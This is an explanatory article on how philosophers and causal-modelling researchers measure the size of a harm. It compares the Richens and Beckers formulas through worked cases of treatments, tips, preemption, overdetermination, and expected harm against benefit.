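# Measuring how much harm an act does and adding it up across people and uncertain outcomes

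## From whether an act harms to how much it harms

Measuring harm means putting a number on how much worse off an act leaves someone, so that people can compare acts, risks and policies by the harm they do. The subject lies between moral philosophy, which includes the study of what harm is, and decision theory, the study of choice when outcomes are uncertain. It also draws heavily on the statistics of cause and effect. It matters most when every option may hurt someone, as in medicine, road safety and the design of automated systems.

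The dominant accounts of harm in philosophy compare what happened with what would otherwise have happened. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, states one version, the counterfactual comparative account, on which an event is harmful overall for a person if and only if that person is better off in the closest possible world where the event does not occur. That world matches ours except that it lacks the event and whatever followed from it. If a cyclist breaks a wrist in a collision and would otherwise have ridden home unhurt, the collision harmed the cyclist. If a doctor gives a useless pill to a patient who dies of an infection, the pill did no harm, because the patient would have died without it.

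Philosophers have found many problems with the counterfactual account of harm. Ben Bradley called the notion of harm itself a "Frankensteinian jumble" and proposed replacing it with better-behaved notions. Adam Wingårdh, a doctoral student at the London School of Economics, still describes counterfactual accounts as dominant, though he argues against them. His new paper is the subject of LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026).

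Hanna's version covers only whether an event harms someone, but the comparison it relies on can also measure how much. In *Explaining Harm*, Pitcovski (2022) states a version on which an event harms a person to the extent that she would have been better off without it. Whether it harms her depends only on which of the two outcomes is better for her, and the amount of harm is the difference in how well off she is between them. Pitcovski goes on to reject this version too.

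Measuring the size of a harm requires utility, a numerical measure of how good an outcome is for a person. A ranking of outcomes is enough to decide whether an act harms someone, but measuring how much it harms them requires equal differences in utility to matter equally, so that a fall from 0.8 to 0.6 is as bad for the person as a fall from 0.4 to 0.2. Every calculation of harm in this field makes this assumption, which is stronger than it may look.

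### Why a verdict is not enough

In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) describe a self-driving car that detects a stationary car ahead on a highway. It will hit that car within 8 seconds, but the system for handing over control gives the driver, Bob, 10 seconds to react. The software instead steers into the safety fence, injuring Bob. Doing nothing would have injured both drivers much more severely. Bob says the car harmed him and that he would have found a better way out if it had alerted him.

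Whatever one thinks of Bob's complaint, a yes-or-no test of harm is little help to an engineer writing the rule for the next car. Someone gets hurt whether or not the car steers, but the two options differ in how many people are hurt and how badly. The engineer can't use the test to choose between them, because it gives the same result for a bruise and a broken spine.

In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) turn their earlier yes-or-no definition of harm into a quantitative one, because in practice people often want the least harmful of several possible interventions. They hold that the yes-or-no question still comes first, since it makes sense to ask how much harm occurred only after establishing that some did.

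Beckers and colleagues also cite the European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, the European Union's regulation on artificial intelligence, which would have classed certain systems as high-risk based on both the severity of the possible harm and its probability. They quote only the proposal, but the Act as adopted also pairs severity with probability. Recital 52, part of the explanatory preamble, keeps the proposal's wording, as the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* show. The binding text goes further by defining "risk" in the European Commission's *Article 3* as a "combination" of how likely harm is to occur and how severe it would be. Amendments that came into force on 27 July 2026 did not change this definition. They changed the article's definition of a "safety component" and added two definitions of company size, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital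 Omnibus on AI* (2026).

With those additions, Article 3 defines 70 terms but not "harm", and it gives no rule for the "combination" of probability and severity. The usual candidate is expected harm, which is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, added up over all the possible harms. For example, a fault with a 1 in 100 chance of causing a harm of size 10 has an expected harm of 0.01 × 10 = 0.1. A second fault, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a harm of size 1,000, has the same expected harm, 0.0001 × 1,000 = 0.1. Regulators could all combine probability with severity and still rank these faults differently. One who uses expected harm will treat them alike, one who fears the worst case will call the second riskier, and one who thinks a 1 in 10,000 chance is too small to consider will call the first riskier.

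The definition also leaves out how many people a harm reaches and who they are. The European Parliament's negotiating text, which the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert reproduces, also defined "significant risk". That definition covered how long the effects last and whether they fall on an individual, many people or a particular group, but it does not appear in the adopted Article 3. AI developers work with similar lists. Anthropic's *Our approach to understanding and addressing AI harms* includes likelihood, scale, affected populations, duration and causality among the factors the company considers. An assessor can use such a list to decide what to look at, but not to decide how much a longer duration should count against a smaller number of victims.

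### Two treatments with the same survival rate

The standard example in this literature comes from Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, who proposed a statistical definition of harm meant for use in automated decisions. A disease kills half of the patients who go untreated. Doctors have two treatments for it:

- Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, in whom the disease runs its course as if untreated.
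- Treatment 2 cures 80% of patients and kills the other 20%.

If 1,000 patients receive each treatment, Treatment 1 cures 600 and has no effect on the other 400, of whom 200 die from the disease. Treatment 2 cures 800 and kills 200. Either way, 800 patients survive.

Let a patient's utility be 1 for survival and 0 for death. The expected utility of Treatment 1 is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.8, and that of Treatment 2 is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. The average treatment effect (the survival rate with treatment minus the rate without it) is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 for both. Any method based only on how many patients live and die therefore cannot distinguish the two treatments.

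Yet doctors systematically favour Treatment 1, according to Richens and colleagues. They cite no study of what doctors choose, and neither do Beckers and colleagues, who repeat the claim, so it is best read as an appeal to the reader's own reaction. That reaction is easy to share, because patients who die under Treatment 1 die of the disease, while those who die under Treatment 2 are killed by the doctor's drug, and some of them would have recovered without treatment.

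That last clause is about something nobody observes. It concerns potential outcomes: the outcomes a person would have under each available action, whether or not anyone takes that action. Four of the kinds of patient that the example allows look like this:

| Patient | Untreated | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | dies | lives | lives |
| B | dies | dies | lives |
| C | lives | lives | dies |
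| D | dies | dies | dies |

Each patient gets one treatment or none, so we observe only one entry in each row. A large trial can estimate the survival rate in each column, but these rates alone do not determine how the entries combine within a row. The two treatments differ in how their entries combine. Treatment 2 looks bad because of Patient C, and the column totals do not show how many patients are like C.

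Both groups of researchers use causal models to reason about rows. A causal model is a set of equations describing how each variable depends on the others. Some variables are background facts, whose values come from outside the model, and a context is one full setting of them. A simple model of the two treatments needs three background facts about a patient: whether the disease would be fatal if left alone, whether Treatment 1 works in this body, and whether Treatment 2 cures or kills. These can be seen as facts about the patient's genes, as Beckers and colleagues do for the two treatments. Each fact has two possible values, so there are eight contexts. Under the equation for survival, an untreated patient lives if the disease is not fatal, a patient on Treatment 1 lives if the treatment works or the disease is not fatal, and a patient on Treatment 2 lives if that treatment cures.

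Once the context and the action are fixed, the equation determines the outcome. To find out what would have happened to patient C without Treatment 2, we keep C's background facts the same, change the action to "no treatment" and solve the equation again, and we find that C lives. Probability is needed only because the doctor doesn't know which of the eight contexts her patient is in, so she has to assign a probability to each.

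### Compared with what?

Suppose Patient B gets Treatment 1 and dies. B is no worse off than with no treatment, because the disease would have killed B anyway, but is worse off than with Treatment 2, which would have saved B's life. Both comparisons are correct, so we have to choose which one measures harm, and we can't make that choice by arithmetic.

Richens and colleagues define harm as what a person loses relative to what would have followed from a default action, which the analyst picks to suit the question. The choice of default can determine whether the same omission counts as a harm. In their example, a doctor and a passing bystander each fail to treat a patient who then dies. The doctor's clinical guidelines required Treatment 1, so that is the natural default, and the failure to treat counts as an expected harm. The bystander had no duty of care, so the natural default is doing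 nothing. Since the bystander did nothing, the harm is zero, though failing to benefit the patient may be bad in its own way.

Beckers and colleagues prefer to use a level of utility as the default, so that an act harms a person only if their outcome falls below that level. They accept that people will disagree about where to set it. In one of their cases, a hospital's automated system for reading brain scans is more accurate overall than human doctors, but misses an operable tumour and the patient dies. The family points out that a human would probably have caught it. The hospital might reply that using the system is the best available policy, and that the only fair comparison is with outcomes that could have occurred under that policy. Beckers and colleagues treat this as a dispute about the right default, and count it as a strength of their definition that it makes the dispute explicit.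 That seems fair, but it means two people can agree on every fact, calculate correctly and still report different amounts of harm. In the running example, the two groups report different harm figures for the same two treatments partly because they use different defaults.

### From one number to a ranking

To get from potential outcomes to a decision, someone has to compute the size of the harm in each context, take the probability-weighted average over the possible contexts, and decide how much benefit would justify it. Those probabilities have to be estimated from data on how groups fare under each action, even though harm depends on how the same person would fare under different actions. A policy that affects many people requires adding up the harm across them, and a plain sum counts a unit of harm equally whoever suffers it. One may also want to adjust the total for how the harm is distributed,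 for instance when it all falls on one neighbourhood.

Beckers and colleagues argue that adding up every person's expected harm, the obvious way to combine harms across people and uncertain outcomes, can give counterintuitive or inappropriate answers. For example, they compare a policy that is certain to harm one particular person with a policy that gives each of n people a 1/n chance of the same harm. Both policies have the same total expected harm, but many people find the first worse, and they cite a long line of work in psychology on how troubling it is to single out one victim.

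A rule could reflect that reaction with a penalty, but the result would then depend on whether the penalty is applied before or after averaging over outcomes. Suppose n is 100, a lottery decides who suffers under the second policy, and the rule adds one unit to the total whenever any one person bears more than half a unit of harm. If the averaging comes first, the chosen victim under the first policy has an expected harm of 1, which triggers the penalty and brings the total to 2. Under the lottery, each person has an expected harm of 0.01, so there is no penalty and the total stays at 1. The lottery therefore ranks as less harmful. If the penalty is instead applied to each possible outcome before averaging, the two policies tie at 2, because one person bears a full unit of harm in every outcome.

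## The size of a harm when all the facts are known

When we know every background fact about a case, we can calculate the harm without probabilities. Both groups working with causal models subtract how well off the person is from how well off they would have been, but they disagree about which alternative to use for the comparison. As a result, one group's measure can assign no harm to an event that the other's counts as the loss of a life.

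### Two formulas

Richens and colleagues compare the action someone took with a single other action, the default. In one known context their formula is

harm = max(0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y))

Here a is the action taken and ā is the default action. The letter x stands for circumstances that the action cannot influence, such as a patient's medical history. The actual outcome is y, and y* is the outcome the default action would have produced. U is the person's utility, which may depend on the action and the circumstances as well as on the outcome. The "max(0, ...)" stops harm from going below zero. If the default would have been worse, the harm is 0, and a twin formula with the two utilities swapped records the difference as a benefit. (When some facts are unknown, the full version averages over the possible values of y*.)

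Beckers and colleagues use

harm = max(0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o))

where o is the actual outcome, o′ is the outcome under some alternative action, u gives the utility of each, and d is the default utility. The term min(d, u(o′)) picks whichever is lower, the default or what the alternative would have delivered. So nobody suffers harm by missing something that no action could have brought about, or by missing more than the default. We then repeat the calculation for every alternative action and outcome such that the act, rather than the alternative, caused o rather than o′, and keep the largest result. If there is no such pair, the harm is 0.

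Their example is a restaurant bill of $100. The waiter's utility is the tip divided by 100, and since a 20% tip is customary, the default d is 0.2. Alice has only $5 with her, tips must be in cash, and there is no cash machine nearby. If she leaves all $5, the waiter suffers no harm, because she could not have left more. If she leaves $1, the best alternative was worth 0.05, which is below the default, so the harm is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04.

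If Alice instead has $30 and leaves $1, the best alternative is worth 0.3, but the default caps the comparison at 0.2, so the harm is 0.2 − 0.01 = 0.19. This is nearly five times the harm in the previous case, although the waiter receives $1 in both. Any tip of $20 or more does no harm, whereas maximising the waiter's utility would require Alice to give all $30.

Richens and colleagues misplace a bracket when they restate the formula in order to criticise it. They print max(0, min(d, u(o′) − u(o))), which would mean that Alice does a harm of 0.1 by tipping $20 out of $30. Beckers and colleagues make the same mistake in a proof in their appendix. Richens and colleagues use the correct version in their worked example, so their objections don't depend on the error.

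Richens and colleagues would get the same figures for all these tips if they took "leave 20%, or as much of it as you can" as Alice's default action, but the formulas give different figures in more complicated cases.

### A default action or a default utility

Both groups can handle the standard puzzle about failing to benefit someone, in which a man considers giving a friend his golf clubs but keeps them. Few people would say he harmed his friend. Richens and colleagues get a harm of zero by making "keep the clubs" the default action, and Beckers and colleagues by setting the default utility at the friend's level without clubs. In both accounts, the verdict can also depend on context, as it did for the doctor and the bystander. Beckers and colleagues find it plausible that a professional golfer who has bought his caddy a set of clubs every season harms the caddy in a year when he doesn't.

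In another version of the example, a robber will attack the friend unless he is holding a golf club. The man doesn't know about her and keeps his clubs, and she robs his friend. The friend's utility is 0 if he is robbed, 0.8 if he isn't robbed and has no clubs, and 1 if he isn't robbed and has clubs. With "keep the clubs" as the default action, the man still does zero harm. Richens and colleagues think this is correct, because he had no obligation to give anything away. With a default utility of 0.8, the harm is 0.8.

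Beckers and colleagues accept that result. In their view, causing someone to go without golf clubs is quite different from causing a robbery, and harm is a morally neutral notion. Forest fires harm people, but nobody holds the fires responsible. This position is consistent, but it means that a court could not infer the man's guilt from the size of the harm.

Measuring harm against a default action can give zero even when the act leaves someone worse off. Suppose a doctor prescribes a standard and very reliable drug, and the patient has a rare allergic reaction much worse than the original illness. If the default is to follow clinical guidelines, the doctor's action is compared with itself, so the harm is zero. Beckers and colleagues regard this as a plain error, since the doctor clearly harmed the patient. Richens and colleagues reply that nobody has to use that default. Someone who asks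 whether a drug harmed a patient usually means compared with no treatment, which gives a positive harm. Richens and colleagues compare choosing a default to the way a statistician has to name a baseline before estimating the effect of a treatment.

Beckers and colleagues object that this doesn't settle which actions may serve as defaults, and that a default has little purpose if any action will do. That's true, but they offer no general method for choosing a default utility either. In *The question‐centered account of harm and benefit*, the philosopher Thieme argues that the counterfactual account is wrong to judge every act by the same criterion, because only some acts, the relevant alternatives, bear directly on the questions that a situation raises about a person's good.

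There is some evidence that people judge outcomes against a default that moves. Beckers and colleagues cite experiments by Rigoli and colleagues in which people chose differently in a setting described as low-value than in one described as high-value, even though the possible payoffs and their probabilities were the same. Rigoli and colleagues attribute this to a change in utility. Beckers and colleagues think a change in the default would explain it equally well, and they call for new experiments to distinguish the two explanations.

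### One alternative or all of them

The four patients from the treatment example show how the choice of alternatives affects the size of the harm. The table covers cases where a treated patient dies. Survival has utility 1 and death has utility 0. The default action for Richens and colleagues is no treatment, and the default utility for Beckers and colleagues is that of a cured patient.

| Patient | Treatment given | What would have saved the patient | Harm (Richens and colleagues) | Harm (Beckers and colleagues) |
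|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | Treatment 2 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 2 | Treatment 1 or no treatment | 1 | 1 |
| D | 1 | nothing | 0 | 0 |
| D | 2 | nothing | 0 | 1 |

The two formulas give different results for Patient B because the first compares Treatment 1 only with no treatment, while the second also includes Treatment 2 in the comparison.

Richens and colleagues complain that this measure compares every drug with the best possible treatment for each individual patient. Researchers normally assess a drug's harms against a placebo, and they describe a drug that works poorly in some patients as less beneficial to them rather than harmful. Richens and colleagues accept that comparison with the best action may be right for a doctor who knows all of a patient's background facts. This section assumes that knowledge, so their complaint has more force when the doctor must act under uncertainty.

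Beckers and colleagues reply that if no treatment is the default, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. Someone who only wanted to minimise harm would then leave 1,000 patients untreated, and 500 would die, rather than give them Treatment 2, under which 200 would die. This is a strong point against using the first formula alone, but Richens and colleagues also count the benefits of treatment in their decision rule.

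Searching all the alternatives also makes the result depend on which ones the model contains. Beckers and colleagues discuss a case from the philosopher Seana Shiffrin in which Veronica pulls the drowning Betty out of a river and breaks her arm. Let Betty's utility be 0 if she drowns, 0.9 with a broken arm and 1 if she escapes unhurt, with a default of 1. If Veronica's only options in the model are to leave Betty or to pull her out and break her arm, the rescue does no harm. If the model includes a gentler rescue, the harm is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. With a fixed default, adding options can raise the harm but never lower it, so a modeller can make almost any act count as harmful by adding enough of them. A lower default limits this. If the default is the utility Betty could expect while drowning, the rescue does no harm in either model.

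### When something else would have done the damage

The last row of the table is odd. Nothing would have saved Patient D, but Beckers and colleagues' account of causation implies that Treatment 2 did D a full unit of harm. The counterfactual account and the basic formula of Richens and colleagues both rely on but-for causation, in which a cause is an event without which the outcome would not have occurred. But-for causation gives strange results in cases of preemption, where one threat does the damage before another can.

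In Ben Bradley's example, Batman drops dead of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. Without the heart attack, the cannonball would have killed him. The heart attack is therefore not a but-for cause of his death, and a simple comparison of utilities gives a harm of 0 − 0 = 0, even though the heart attack killed him.

Beckers and colleagues use a wider notion, actual cause, which comes from Halpern's work on causality. An act, rather than some alternative, is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

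- The act and the outcome both happened.
- There is some set of facts (possibly none) such that, if we hold them as they actually were and switch to the alternative, the outcome changes.
- The cause contains no superfluous parts.

If we hold no facts fixed, the second condition is the but-for test. For Batman, the model needs one variable for his heart stopping and another for the cannonball killing him. He dies if either happens, and the cannonball can kill him only if his heart is still beating when it hits. In fact his heart stopped, so the cannonball did not kill him. If we hold fixed that the cannonball did not kill him, remove the heart attack and solve the equations, his heart doesn't stop and he lives. The heart attack is therefore an actual cause of his death, and with utility 1 for life, 0 for death and a default of 1, the harm is 1. Patient D is in the same position, because Treatment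 2 kills D before the disease can.

Richens and colleagues can get the same figure with a more general version of their formula, which lets the analyst follow an act's effects along some causal paths and ignore others. In their example, Alice steals a man's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. The total harm of the theft is zero, because he would have lost the clubs anyway. To find the direct harm, the analyst ignores the effect of Alice's theft on Eve and assumes that Eve steals nothing, as in the actual case. Without Alice's theft, the man would then still have his clubs, so the direct harm is 1.

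Beckers and colleagues dislike the freedom this gives the analyst, who can choose the paths to suit the answer. Richens and colleagues defend it with a pair of cases that share the same equations:

- A thief takes $1 from a man who has $2, which prevents a more skilful thief from taking both dollars.
- A captor is about to torture a prisoner to death, and a distant shooter who can't stop the captor kills the prisoner painlessly first.

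Suppose the victim's utility is 2 if nothing happens to him, 1 after the milder act and 0 after the worse one. In both cases the direct harm is 2 − 1 = 1 and the total harm is 0. Yet intuitively, the thief harmed his victim and the shooter didn't. Richens and colleagues conclude that people have direct harm in mind when they judge the thief and total harm when they judge the shooter. With a default of 2, the formula of Beckers and colleagues gives a harm of 1 in both cases. Cases with the same equations and utilities will always get the same answer unless the analyst adds something else, such as a choice of paths or a different default for each case.

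The self-driving car from the previous section is another case of preemption, because hitting the fence kept the car from hitting the stationary one. Beckers and colleagues set Bob's utility at 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if his car hits the fence and 0 if it hits the other car. If we hold fixed the fact that there was no collision with the other car and remove the swerve, Bob is unhurt. With a default utility of 1, the harm is therefore 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The basic formula of Richens and colleagues, with "do nothing" as the default action, gives a harm of max(0, 0 − 0.5) = 0.

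Beckers and colleagues also define strict harm, which requires that the alternative would not in fact have left the person even worse off. The manufacturer can argue that the strict harm to Bob was 0, since doing nothing would have injured him more. Bob can reply that the model should include alerting him as an option. If alerting him would have let him escape unhurt, the strict harm is 0.5.

Holding facts fixed can also produce a harm where most people see none. Richens and colleagues imagine a soldier drowning in a river while two enemy sharpshooters watch. The first will shoot him if his officer attempts a rescue, and the second will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. If we hold fixed the fact that the first sharpshooter did not fire, and suppose that the officer attempts a rescue, the soldier lives. The officer's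 inaction is therefore an actual cause of the death and gets a harm of 1, although the soldier would have died whatever the officer did. Beckers and colleagues reply that the theory of causation has the same problem even when harm is not involved, because people give different verdicts on cases with the same causal structure, and they set the problem aside for that reason. They seem right about its source, but it still affects anyone who uses their formula.

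Another objection concerns harms that someone else compensates for. In one example, Bob has $1. Alice hacks his credit card and takes K dollars, and a colleague then gives Bob K dollars out of pity. With a default of $1, the second formula gives a harm of zero, because Bob ends up where he started. To get a harm of K, the default would have to be at least 1 + K dollars, which is more than Bob ever had. Richens and colleagues want to record a direct harm of K, partly so that Alice's punishment can match what she did. Beckers and colleagues say that a reimbursed theft counts as harmful only if harm is a moral notion close to blame. Richens and colleagues are measuring what Alice's act did to Bob, while Beckers and colleagues are measuring how well off he was at the end.

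### A range of acceptable outcomes

So far the default has been a single level of utility, with harm below it. Beckers and colleagues also allow the default to be an interval from a lower bound, d_h, to an upper bound, d_b. Utility below d_h is a harm, utility above d_b is a benefit, and anything between them is neither. The harm formula only replaces d with d_h, and the benefit formula is its mirror image, using d_b.

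Their example is a child's birthday party where guests should bring a present costing between $15 and $20. If the child's utility is the price divided by 100, a $10 present does a harm of 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.05, and bringing nothing does a harm of 0.15. An $18 present is neither harmful nor beneficial, and a $30 present gives a benefit of 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10.

This matches how people talk about presents and tips, but it breaks a link between harm and utility. For Richens and colleagues, benefit minus harm always equals the difference in utility between the act and the default action. With an interval, some real losses count as neither harm nor benefit. A guest who spends $15 instead of $20 leaves the child worse off by 0.05, but both formulas give zero. Beckers and colleagues point out that most cost-benefit analyses set the two bounds equal, and suggest that this standard approach may need rethinking.

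### Harms that do not add up

Two poisoners, acting independently, each put a full lethal dose into the same glass. The victim would still die if either dose were removed, so each poisoning has a harm of zero. The two poisonings together have a harm of 1, because the victim would live if neither dose were in the glass. Philosophers call this overdetermination.

Actual causation doesn't help here as it did with Batman. There we could hold fixed the fact that the cannonball hadn't killed him, but here the second dose really was in the glass. Under the definition that Beckers and colleagues use, only the two poisonings together are a cause of the death, and each one is just part of that cause.

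The mismatch can also go the other way, as the table shows. The table uses the plain counterfactual difference, and in the poisoning cases life has utility 1 and death has utility 0.

| Case | Harm of the first act | Harm of the second act | Harm of both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two full doses, each fatal | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Two half doses, fatal only together | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two painkillers | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 (a benefit of 0.6) |

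The painkiller example comes from *Plural harm* (Carlson, Johansson and Risberg 2023). A man with a terrible headache takes two pills, which cure it but give him heartburn. One pill would have cured it without the heartburn, and if he hadn't taken one of them, he would still have taken the other. In the table, his utility is 0.2 with the headache, 0.8 with heartburn and 1 with neither. Each pill makes him worse off than he would have been without it, but the two together make him much better off than if he had taken neither.

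Taken literally, the formula of Beckers and colleagues gives the pair of half doses a harm of 0, which is an even stranger result. Each half dose is a cause of the death on its own, so the pair has a superfluous part and doesn't count as a cause.

One response, which Derek Parfit suggested and Neil Feit developed, is that several events can harm a person together even if none of them does so alone. On the simplest version, a group of events harms someone if she would have been better off had none of them occurred, and no smaller group within it passes the same test. The second condition excludes groups that contain irrelevant events, such as the two poisonings plus the song of a nearby blackbird, which would otherwise count as harming the victim.

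Feit has a version that measures the amount of harm. A group of events harms a person to degree n if she would have been better off by n had none of them happened, and the same is not true of any smaller group within it. A group also harms her to degree n if it is made up of groups that each meet this condition. The two poisonings together then harm the victim to degree 1, as they should.

Carlson and colleagues think the painkiller case refutes this. Each pill harms the man to degree 0.2, so together they harm him to degree 0.2. Feit also treats benefit as the converse of harm, and on the matching definition the two pills together benefit him to degree 0.6. The pair would then be both harmful and beneficial overall for him, which they regard as a contradiction. They also find the rule arbitrary. Suppose removing both of two events would not help someone. The pair harms her if removing either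 event alone would make her better off by 5, but not if removing one would make her better off by 5 and removing the other by 10.

Feit could stop treating benefit as the converse of harm. Carlson and colleagues consider this ad hoc, since the counterfactual account is as plausible for benefit as for harm. Feit relies on plural harm in *How Harms Can Be Better than Benefits* (2022), where he answers another objection from Carlson and colleagues, that on the counterfactual account an act that harms someone might leave her better off than an alternative that would benefit her.

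Others keep the plain comparison, and Hanna defends it against two common objections. Petersson (2018), in *Over-determined Harms and Harmless Pluralities*, argues that the appeal to groups rests on a mistake about which comparison is relevant, and that in these cases the group doesn't make anyone worse off either. He would rather give up plural harm than the idea that harming someone means making a difference for the worse. The position is principled, but it seems to imply that nobody harms a victim who is given two lethal doses, either separately or together.

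Replacing the plain comparison has not yet solved the problem of combined acts. Risberg and Johansson (2025) argue in *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm* that Daniel Immerman's recent alternative fails when one agent does several things at once.

Anyone measuring harm needs to decide what counts as one act before calculating. If two factories poison the same river, adding up the harm each one does may give zero, the right total or twice the right total, depending on how the two discharges combine. Dividing a joint harm between the people responsible requires another rule, which neither formula supplies.

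### How hard the calculation is

The formula of Richens and colleagues takes little computation once the model is in place. You change the action to the default, solve the equations again and subtract. To apply the definition of Beckers and colleagues, you have to search through the alternative actions and, for each one, through the sets of facts you might hold fixed. With 20 yes-or-no facts there are about a million such sets, and with 40 there are about a trillion.

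They prove that even deciding whether an act did harm belongs to a class of problems that computer scientists believe to be intractable. The time needed probably grows exponentially with the number of variables, so no shortcut is likely to work in every case. Finding the size of the harm takes only a little more work. A program can list the possible sizes in order, check whether the harm is at least as large as the middle one, discard half the list and repeat. With 1,000 possible sizes, about ten checks are enough, although each one may be very hard.

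Beckers and colleagues doubt that this will matter much in practice. Many cases of interest involve few variables with few possible values, so a computer can check every possibility. Large policy decisions involve more, but Beckers and colleagues expect symmetries to help, and a policymaker can also use a simpler model that leaves out detail. The but-for test is often good enough, and it requires searching only through alternative actions, not sets of facts.

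Richens and colleagues are more concerned about the restriction to a few variables with a few values. They note that their own simple model of a drug's effects doesn't fit it, because both the dose and the response vary continuously. The objection looks weaker than it sounds for that model. It has one action and one outcome, with no variables between them to hold fixed, and an analyst could round the doses to the nearest milligram and compare them all. The objection is stronger for a system that makes a long series of treatment decisions with many effects on the patient, because the number of combinations soon becomes too large to check.

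## Expected harm and its price in benefit

A doctor who doesn't know which context her patient is in can still calculate an action's expected harm by averaging the harm it would do in each context, weighted by that context's probability. Both groups working with causal models average this way, so any difference between their figures comes from the harms they assign within the contexts.

Both groups assume that three facts about the patient are independent. The disease would be fatal if untreated with probability 0.5, Treatment 1 would work with probability 0.6, and Treatment 2 would cure with probability 0.8 and otherwise kill. Multiplying the probabilities gives the share of each kind of patient. Patients A to D were introduced earlier, and E and F are the remaining kinds.

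| Patient | Untreated | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 | Share of patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | dies | lives | lives | 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.24 |
| B | dies | dies | lives | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.16 |
| C | lives | lives | dies | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 |
| D | dies | dies | dies | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.04 |
| E | dies | lives | dies | 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.06 |
| F | lives | lives | lives | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 |

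### Zero and 10%, or 16% and 20%

Richens and colleagues take no treatment as the default, so they look for patients who would live untreated but die under the treatment. Treatment 1 has no such patients, so its expected harm is 0. Patient C is such a patient under Treatment 2, so that treatment's expected harm is 0.10 × 1 = 0.10.

If 1,000 patients get Treatment 2, 200 die, and 100 of those would have lived without it. After any one of the 200 deaths, nobody knows whether the patient was a C. The formula therefore assigns each death a harm of 0.10 / 0.20 = 0.5.

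Beckers and colleagues set the default utility to that of a cured patient and compare each treatment with every other option. Under Treatment 1, Patients B and D die. Treatment 2 would have saved B, so B's harm is 1. Nothing would have saved D, and Treatment 1 let the disease run its course, so D's harm is 0. The expected harm is 0.16 × 1 + 0.04 × 0 = 0.16.

Treatment 2 kills Patients C, D and E before the disease can, so it is an actual cause of all three deaths. The expected harm is 0.10 + 0.04 + 0.06 = 0.20.

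Both groups conclude that Treatment 1 is less harmful, but the gap that Beckers and colleagues find comes entirely from Patient D. If they used but-for causation, the sum for Treatment 2 would exclude D and come to 0.10 + 0.06 = 0.16, the same as for Treatment 1. Their explanation of why doctors prefer Treatment 1 therefore depends on the 4% of patients whom no option could have saved, which seems an odd reason for the preference.

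The 16% also depends on which other treatments the hospital offers. If the only alternative to Treatment 1 is no treatment, nobody who dies under Treatment 1 could have done better, so its expected harm is 0. Once the hospital offers Treatment 2, that figure rises to 0.16, although Treatment 1 still has the same effect on every patient. If a third drug cured everyone, both B and D would count as harmed, and the expected harm of Treatment 1 would rise to 0.20, the same as Treatment 2. This makes sense if harm means falling short of what the doctor could have done for the patient, but less sense if harm is a property of the drug.

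### Medication or surgery

Minimizing expected harm and maximizing expected utility can lead to different decisions, as Beckers and colleagues show with a choice between medication and surgery. Medication keeps the patient stable without a cure, for a utility of 0.5. Surgery cures the patient (utility 1) with probability 1 − p and kills the patient (utility 0) with probability p. The expected utility is 0.5 for medication and 1 − p for surgery, so surgery has the higher expected utility whenever p is below 0.5.

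Suppose that the patient finds any departure from normal health unacceptable, so the default utility is 1. Beckers and colleagues then give an expected harm of 0.5 for medication and p for surgery, which again favours surgery. These figures are simply the default minus the expected utility. Read literally, their own definition seems to give smaller ones, because it never compares an outcome with more than the alternative would have delivered:

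- **Medication.** If surgery would have succeeded, the harm is min(1, 1) − 0.5 = 0.5. If surgery would have killed the patient, the harm is 0. The expected harm is 0.5(1 − p).
- **Surgery.** If it succeeds, the harm is 0. If it kills the patient, medication would have given 0.5, so the harm is min(1, 0.5) − 0 = 0.5. The expected harm is 0.5p.

The published figures would be right if there were another option that would have left the patient in full health whatever happened in surgery. The error doesn't affect the choice, because surgery has the lower expected harm on either set of figures as long as p is below 0.5.

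Now suppose the patient has taken the medication for years and is used to it, so 0.5 is a sensible default. Medication then does no harm, because the patient gets exactly the default. Surgery still has an expected harm of 0.5p, and here the published figure agrees with the definition. Someone minimising expected harm now chooses medication.

With p = 0.01, surgery has an expected harm of 0.005 under either default. Changing the default lowers the expected harm of medication from 0.495 to 0, and that alone reverses the choice. The choice therefore depends on a fact about the patient's history. Beckers and colleagues accept this. They say in their earlier paper that the default should strictly be a function of the context, but they use a single number for simplicity.

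They see the reversal as an advantage because it captures the idea that nobody should risk a bad outcome when another option guarantees one that is good enough. That is appealing if surgery kills one patient in five. But with a default of 0.5, the harm-minimiser refuses surgery whenever the probability of death, p, is above zero, and so gives up a near-certain cure even when p is one in a million. Minimising harm leaves out any gain above the default, so a usable rule has to count benefits as well.

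### Gains as benefit minus harm

Richens and colleagues build their rule on the link between their measures of harm and benefit. In any one context, at least one of the two is zero, and the other is the whole difference in utility between the action and the default action. So

benefit − harm = utility of the action − utility of the default action

Multiply both sides by the probability of the context and sum over all contexts, and the same relation holds for the averages:

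expected benefit − expected harm = expected utility of the action − expected utility of the default action

With no treatment as the default, the two treatments benefit patients who would otherwise have died. Treatment 1 saves A and E, for an expected benefit of 0.24 + 0.06 = 0.30, and harms nobody. Treatment 2 saves A and B, for an expected benefit of 0.24 + 0.16 = 0.40, but has an expected harm of 0.10. Subtracting expected harm from expected benefit gives 0.30 for both treatments, which matches the rise in survival from 50% to 80%.

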